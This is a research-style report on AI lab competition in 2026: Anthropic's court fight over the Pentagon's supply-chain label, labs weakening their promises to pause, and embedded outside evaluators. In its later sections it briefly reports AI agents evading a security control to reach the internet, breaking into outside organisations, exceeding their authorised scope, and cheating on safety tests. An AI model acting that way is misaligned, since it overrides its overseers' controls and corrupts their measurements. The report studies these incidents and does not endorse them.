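Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. In the California case, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after declaring the company a danger, telling it "we are very close here", and was still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model. She found that the government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

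However, Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so her ruling could protect Anthropic from punishment but couldn't keep it from losing Pentagon business to OpenAI.

Under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, Anthropic had to bring its challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, judges there refused to suspend the label while they considered the case, in an order reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a limited financial loss for one company against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war. The United States had begun fighting Iran within days of the break with Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen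 LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The court upheld the label 2–1 on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority held that the law doesn't require the government to show malice. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of Amodei's public statements, whereas Lin had concluded the opposite.

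The majority's reasoning also creates a risk for rival labs. Every lab trains its own models, and OpenAI's published terms let it run and update filters on a system the military is using, which is more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon could probably apply the same designation to OpenAI if the two had a dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer makes a similar point about contractors in general and asks whether a cloud company that cut off service over unpaid bills would qualify. OpenAI had publicly opposed the designation, but a dispute with the Pentagon is now riskier for it than when it signed.

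The dispute was unresolved in early December 2026. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks it will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

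The administration has been divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was keeping the ban despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic listed its shares, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because it would not allow the uses the Pentagon needed. According to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a reposted account of the interview, he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work. The same account notes that the military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so replacing it took some time.

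### What xAI and Google agreed to

xAI accepted "all lawful purposes" before Anthropic's deadline and, as far as is publicly known, asked for no exceptions of its own. Musk's lab was the least restrictive supplier available, but the Pentagon did not treat Grok as good enough to replace Claude by itself. That made OpenAI's decision matter more than xAI's.

Google took longer to reach an agreement, but in late April The Information reported that it had signed one for classified work covering "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Its terms mentioned both of Anthropic's exceptions but made neither enforceable,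 and they were weaker than OpenAI's on technical control. Google accepted the clause that about 800 of its employees had asked it to refuse in the February letter.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not with Anthropic.

### Did the rivals make refusal futile?

The dispute is the clearest case of one lab's rivals replacing it. Hegseth cited other vendors in the meeting where he threatened Anthropic, OpenAI signed within hours of the break, and by May the Pentagon had several replacements. Anthropic lost the work, was given a damaging label and spent most of a year in court, while the military still obtained frontier AI for "all lawful purposes" from three of Anthropic's competitors. If Google and OpenAI had also refused, the Pentagon would have had to rely on Grok, compel a company to supply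 it, or accept some version of the limits. Pentagon officials worried about engineers at rival labs, which suggests they understood this.

The refusal still had some effect. Before February, few people outside the government had noticed the "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic's public refusal gave staff, customers and lawyers something to compare OpenAI's contract with, and people who disliked OpenAI's terms could switch to Claude within minutes. OpenAI then obtained a ban on using bought data to track Americans and a requirement for a new agreement before the NSA could use its models. Neither term was in the February contract, though both bind the Pentagon only as far as its lawyers read them honestly.

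Whether this counts as a constraint on OpenAI depends on how sincere Altman's memo was. If he wanted the limits he described to his staff, the pressure only helped him get more of what he already wanted. If he wanted the contract above all, as Amodei alleged, staff and customers forced him to ask for terms he had been ready to do without. OpenAI signed after about three days of talks and reopened the contract only after the criticism, which suggests it would have accepted the weaker wording. The pressure therefore seems to have constrained OpenAI modestly. The amendment changed the terms on surveillance, where customers could imagine themselves as the targets, but not the clause on weapons.

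The effect also did not extend beyond OpenAI. Google signed weaker terms two months later, when fewer people were paying attention, and xAI never faced the same scrutiny. A public refusal can embarrass the rival that steps in immediately, but the effect seems to weaken with each later contract.

The appeals court's decision on rehearing will affect how much business the next lab to refuse the Pentagon could lose. If the court strikes down the label, the lab loses a contract to a competitor, a loss Anthropic could easily afford. If the label stands, the lab also risks losing business with every contractor that would rather not work out which of its uses of the model are allowed.

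## Has competition strengthened or weakened the labs' own safety rules?

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed within two years. Competition probably helped the frameworks spread, though governments set the deadlines. Since then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened the promise that could hold them back most, which was to stop if their safeguards fell short.

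### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted its approach to be "exportable", so that others could use it.

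Governments soon asked for something similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

| Lab | First framework | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | It had taken advice from the nonprofit now called METR |
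| OpenAI | December 2023 | Britain had asked leading labs that autumn to publish their safety policies |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | The Seoul deadline was a week away |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | The Seoul deadline had arrived |

OpenAI is the lab most likely to have matched Anthropic's safety policy. About five weeks after Anthropic announced that policy, OpenAI said it was writing its own. The resulting Preparedness Framework had the same basic design, in which higher levels of risk triggered stronger safeguards. But OpenAI was also responding to the British government, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain the decision.

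The dates for Meta and xAI suggest that the Seoul promise prompted them to publish their frameworks. But the promise was not enough by itself, since the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai also signed it and neither had a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The American labs had other reasons to publish. They were hiring from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic, and California was moving towards SB 53, which requires the largest developers to have a framework. Most likely, Anthropic provided the template and governments made the slower labs write their own frameworks.

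For the first year and a half, the frameworks placed little burden on the labs because no model had reached the levels that required expensive safeguards. That changed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI applied its "high" biological safeguards to a new agent in July, and xAI described similar filters in August. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei counts aggressive filtering of biology questions among the decisions that hurt Anthropic.

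This is the best evidence that the labs converged on stricter safety measures in practice as well as in what they published, but it is weaker evidence that rivals caused the convergence. The labs' models were becoming good at biology in the same few months, so each lab's own rules could have produced the same result.

Labs have since written another kind of document to comply with laws. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its duties under Californian and European law, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond them. If OpenAI copied this split from Anthropic, the labs were matching each other in a way that probably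 keeps regulators from enforcing their more ambitious promises.

### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework and added a provision about competitors: "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards ..." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

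OpenAI loosened other rules in the same revision. Fortune reported that tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, previously mandatory, became voluntary. OpenAI also removed the two lowest of its four risk levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, acknowledges the argument that they did nothing, since every decent model would be at least "medium" and everyone had agreed that medium-risk models could go on sale. Its author still thought the levels were worth having.

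Anthropic had a similar provision six months earlier, in its October 2024 policy. It could lower its safeguards if another lab crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision, the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

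Such provisions have a reasonable defence. If a rival sells a model that will help anyone build a weapon, a criminal whom Claude or ChatGPT turns away can switch to that model, as any other customer could. Keeping the safeguard then costs the careful lab money without protecting many people.

The least careful developer could lower everyone's standards. Each lab would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, although it can see little of the rival's work. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that such clauses encourage a collective race to the bottom. OpenAI's four conditions reduce that danger, especially the requirement to announce any change, because its critics and recruits could then object.

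### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That was also the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, though nothing public connects the two. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said that Anthropic's system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind. The new version drops the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do.

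The reason Anthropic gave in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a "collective action problem". It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

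The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate most AI research. Anthropic recommends that every lab with such a system be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself promises only to finish some ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings for outside review.

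Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors. An appendix on rivals covers three cases, two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
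- **All competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

The promise to delay while ahead will seldom apply if the top labs stay as close as they have been. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model takes only as much care as its lead allows. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that all of them are careful, so a single careless lab cancels it. The promise to copy a better safeguard turns the race to the top into a rule, but it applies only when copying places little burden on the lab, so it commits the lab to matching others without accepting a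 constraint.

Anthropic softened the change somewhat in April. By the July 2026 version, it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, so dropping the promise did not stop it from choosing to slow down.

Many people had understood the old policy as binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's defence of the new version, wrote that staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. The employee had already written in the post that the company had always been able to revise its rules and had always warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

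Anthropic had also narrowed its rules close to an earlier deadline. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it dropped the requirement that its new security standard protect against employees who might steal a model. It said it did so because the main danger at that level was misuse by large numbers of customers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments, but that breaking them openly shows more integrity than breaking them silently later.

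Whether Anthropic was right depends on what a lone pause would achieve. In Gan's model, rivals ease off when one lab nearly stops its capability research, which contradicts the idea that pausing alone is useless. But the model leaves out Anthropic's main worry, the loss of a careful lab's research and influence. And in a version with a smaller commercial prize, rivals speed up when one lab shows modest restraint. Nobody knows which version is closer to the real industry.

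Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided theirs. They weren't simply following Anthropic, since OpenAI adopted its provision about rivals ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. If these labs had made the promise because researchers insisted on it, they should have kept it after Anthropic dropped its own. But none of them seems to have tried to win recruits by keeping a stronger promise, which suggests that the pledge was popular mainly while nobody expected to have to honour it.

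Anthropic now publishes goals instead of firm commitments and reports whether it has met them. One goal was to build an in-house system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished this in October, almost three months early. The goal led to useful work, but Anthropic chose it and judged the result. The company had also said from the start that it was moderately confident of success, and a goal that a company expects to reach cannot replace a promise to stop.

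### Shorter tests and hurried launches

The labs' safety frameworks contain few rules on how long testing must last. In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

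A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, while GPT-4's testers had six months. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revised framework relies on such tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Competition and automation could both have shortened the testing. GPT-4 was also a much bigger step from its predecessor than o3 was, so some shortening was reasonable, but the public can't tell how much was.

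The clearest case of a rival's launch speeding up a release came in December 2025. Two weeks after Google's Gemini 3 took the lead, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and the company released GPT-5.2 within days. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for its release date. The employees apparently wanted to make the model better, which would not necessarily have made it safer, so the episode is stronger evidence of haste than of reduced care about safety.

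Mowshowitz's *AI #195* describes new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google arriving at almost the same time in November 2026. Such timing proves little, because labs that each release something every few weeks will often launch at about the same time by chance.

In mid-2026 the pressure to delay releases came from the US government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it, and that officials had earlier made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. No competitor has visibly delayed another's release.

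Labs have also published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later, saying the first release was only experimental. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 that April because it did not consider it a frontier model. Both gaps came before the one with xAI's Grok 4. California's law now requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so cards published on time in 2026 are poor evidence that competition has produced a race to the top.

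Outsiders can see less of what labs do before a release. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a model. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the model widely inside the company for a period before outside testers finished their work. This fits the race models' prediction that labs will become less careful first where customers and recruits can't see. Other labs may do the same, or worse, without disclosing it.

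### What the scorecards show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, grades the labs twice a year. It says it aims to offset competitive pressure by making safety practices easy to compare, so that poor ones count against a lab (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence gathered up to 3 June, graded the areas they knew about, and weighed the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

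| Lab | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Preparation for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | D | F |

The labs had improved before this. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had caught up a good deal by the end of 2025. Over the next seven months, Anthropic and Google kept their grades, OpenAI's slipped, Meta's rose and xAI's fell sharply. OpenAI's fall is partly due to rounding, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

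By these grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have moved slightly closer together, but xAI has moved away from them. Competition for reputation may have helped improve Meta, which published a fuller framework and climbed from sixth place to fourth, but it did not help with xAI, which for the first time did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States also explain some of the new documents.

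Editions are only loosely comparable, because the institute added two indicators in 2026, on military use and serious incidents, and changed one panel member. It can't verify what companies tell it. Graders who rely mostly on public documents will also tend to reward labs that publish a lot, which may be part of why information sharing gets the best marks. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method did not suit companies whose models anyone can download (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). The institute is also not a neutral observer. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November it criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

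The same Swedish article cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had just activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the policy still has some effect even without its earlier promise to pause.

The labs seem to have converged on publishing more about their safety rules while promising to give up less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta now all have detailed frameworks, but none has an unconditional promise to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

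Model behavior is separate from the labs' rules, and it varies widely between labs. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a tracker that runs 17 safety tests on models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's larger Gemini 4 models best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the text they read, and attackers succeeded against them less than 3% of the time within 15 attempts.

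Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. He also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and an OpenAI model came first on the cheating test, though Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. These scores suit such a race better than a framework does. A model that cheats in half its tasks is a worse product as well as a less safe one, so customers have their own reason to switch to a competitor, but they have no such reason to reward a lab for promising in its framework to stop.

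## When one lab slowed down in 2026, did its rivals follow?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their written promises to stop by mid-2026. Yet that year OpenAI paused training more than once, Anthropic held back a model for four months, and both kept other models off the market. There is no good evidence that any lab paused training or withheld a model because a rival had done so first. The labs did copy one another's public support for slowing down and, in part, Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

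### The pauses and who could check them

The table lists the pauses, delays and withheld releases that became public in 2026. Several involve reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

| When | Lab | What it held back | Reason given | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Too dangerous for the public | Partly. Anthropic announced the model in April, but the February date is its own |
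| Until 9 July | OpenAI | Full release of GPT-5.6 | The US government wanted time to assess it | Partly. The release date was public |
| August, two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for its next products; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Safety and security work after the attack on Hugging Face | No |
| August, several weeks | Anthropic | External tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning | Security work after its own models' break-ins | No |
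| By mid-September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | No |
| From late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model had got round security controls and reached the internet | No |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Partly. GPT-6 Astra was still OpenAI's best public model in late October |
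| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Better protection against theft, and better alignment | Partly. The share prospectus mentions a delay |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | It wants to get better at spotting misuse | Partly. Buyers can see that a model is missing |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) are the main sources for August. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra, and ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* covers Meta. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the September pause and the training delay.

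The pauses that matter most for safety are the hardest to confirm because they affect models that only the lab's own staff use. Outsiders can see when a product fails to appear, but not when a training run doesn't happen.

### Accidents, and one delay without an accident

OpenAI's August and September pauses followed incidents involving its own AI agents, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. Anthropic announced its August measures on 31 August, thirteen days after OpenAI announced a pause in training. But Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations, so it had its own problems to fix regardless of what OpenAI did.

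The scope of OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain by the accident alone. On 20 September an agent in one training run got past a control on internet access, and OpenAI stopped that run. Within five days it had also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down, and OpenAI may have thought a narrow response would look bad after that. This is a guess, and the only reason OpenAI gave was safety and security.

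Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining is the clearest case of a slowdown not caused by an accident. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. He did not name a rival. Anthropic had made the decision by 26 October, when it filed its prospectus, about a month after OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's managers may have found the delay easier to accept while OpenAI was paused, as Gan's model would predict, but nobody there has said so. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

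Mythos is the clearest test of whether rivals wait, because Anthropic had a strong model and chose not to sell it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sharply critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI did not wait and released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and by June Anthropic's best public model was only about level with it. Holding Mythos back also did not keep it entirely from unauthorised users, since one group gained access on the day Anthropic announced it.

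### From a staff letter to the White House

Staff across the industry asked for a slowdown before any chief executive did. In July 2026 employees of frontier labs began signing a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signature list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 names on 28 July, and the total later passed 1,300. About 24% of those early signatories (267) were anonymous, compared with almost half of those who signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. Staff may have become less afraid to speak, but the new statement also had more signatories and was aimed at the whole industry, which makes it easier to sign than a complaint about one's own employer.

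Amodei borrowed the staff's phrase for his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he later summarised as a three-step plan. Companies would take in embedded evaluators; democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI; and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two need governments to act.

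The leaders of other labs mostly agreed in public. Altman promised to match the evaluators, and Musk wrote on X that "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of the call to slow down, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model.

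Two days after the essay, Altman explained in a longer post what he had agreed to. He wrote that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, but not stopping. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that something is safe enough to do, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman said older safety frameworks had concentrated on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to how labs developed them. He hoped other labs would adopt safety cases too. This could become a real example of matching, but no other lab has publicly credited OpenAI with the idea.

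On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories included Meta, whose chief executive had doubted the need to slow down, and xAI, which had the weakest record on publishing safety information. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies may train models, so a company could comply fully while speeding up.

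The accord also makes it hard to credit Anthropic with what the labs did next. A lab that hired an outside assessor in October might have been copying Anthropic, keeping its promise to the White House, or trying to prevent legislation. Anthropic cited both Amodei's essay and the accord when it announced its own arrangements.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

On 18 September, Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first partner, a choice that was easy to criticise. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture.

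Talks over what evaluators could publish went badly at first. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The labs feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said that it did not want approval over whole reports.

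By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, and on 15 October it announced a better arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can demand narrowly defined cuts, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR accepts no payment for its work, though labs give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

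METR is the only evaluator with that much access. Anthropic has three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, has the lowest and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It needs permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though their reports are subject to cuts, which they can challenge.

METR's access at Anthropic raised the standard for OpenAI, which announced its own programme a month later but did not meet that standard. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI restricts Apollo's conversations with its staff and withholds internal messages from all its evaluators. Competition therefore led OpenAI to adopt the same kind of practice,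 but with less access. There is no sign yet that OpenAI had to match METR's access to keep its researchers or customers.

Before Apollo Research started working inside OpenAI, it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the programme "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. The last condition matters most for constraint, because a lab could publish an honest report about its own risks and carry on. No embedded evaluator at any lab has the power to delay a training run.

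METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help more than either company's promises do. It could tell each lab, in general terms, whether the other was keeping its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on this kind of early warning. The ban on working at two labs that Reuters described would have made that impossible. However, the evaluators' agreements protect each company's secrets, and METR's job is to assess risk rather than to report on one lab to another.

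### Anthropic was still speeding up

METR's earlier study of Anthropic is the best check on whether the company that asked for a slowdown was slowing down itself. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei published his essay about a month after they arrived. The researchers found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with no sign of a slowdown by October. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, so it finished at least one around the time of the essay or later.

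Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 on sale ten days after Amodei's essay, so a rival deciding how to respond in October could see that it was still releasing models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. At about that time, the Washington Post noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic's releases don't make the essay insincere, because Amodei had proposed that companies slow down together, and a model that finishes training in September results from decisions made months earlier.

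METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company was to one of its own danger levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' review, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the later threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

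If she was right, the rivals clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became important. OpenAI and Google were within a few points of Anthropic on public tests, so the company could reasonably say that it was not clearly ahead, which would release it from its main promise to delay. Anthropic therefore chose to delay pretraining when its written rules probably did not require it to.

Competition also limited how well the public could check METR's work. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, admitted in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company's cuts to the report had made it harder to check. He said that revealing what caused the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a fair safety concern, but a company protecting its lead would give the same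 reason, and only METR saw enough to judge which motive mattered more.

### What Google, Meta and xAI did meanwhile

Google supported the call to slow down and then released models faster. It put out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Anthropic. One of them, Carbon, briefly put Google back in first place while OpenAI was without GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was delaying its next training run. Google says the last of the four, Neon, leads Artificial Analysis' ranking of coding agents.

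Google's managers have also talked about self-improvement with more enthusiasm than alarm. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's products for developers, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, has since credited self-improvement with helping Google recover. Amodei wants Congress to slow self-improvement down. Google has not announced a waiting period, a delayed training run or any limit of its own.

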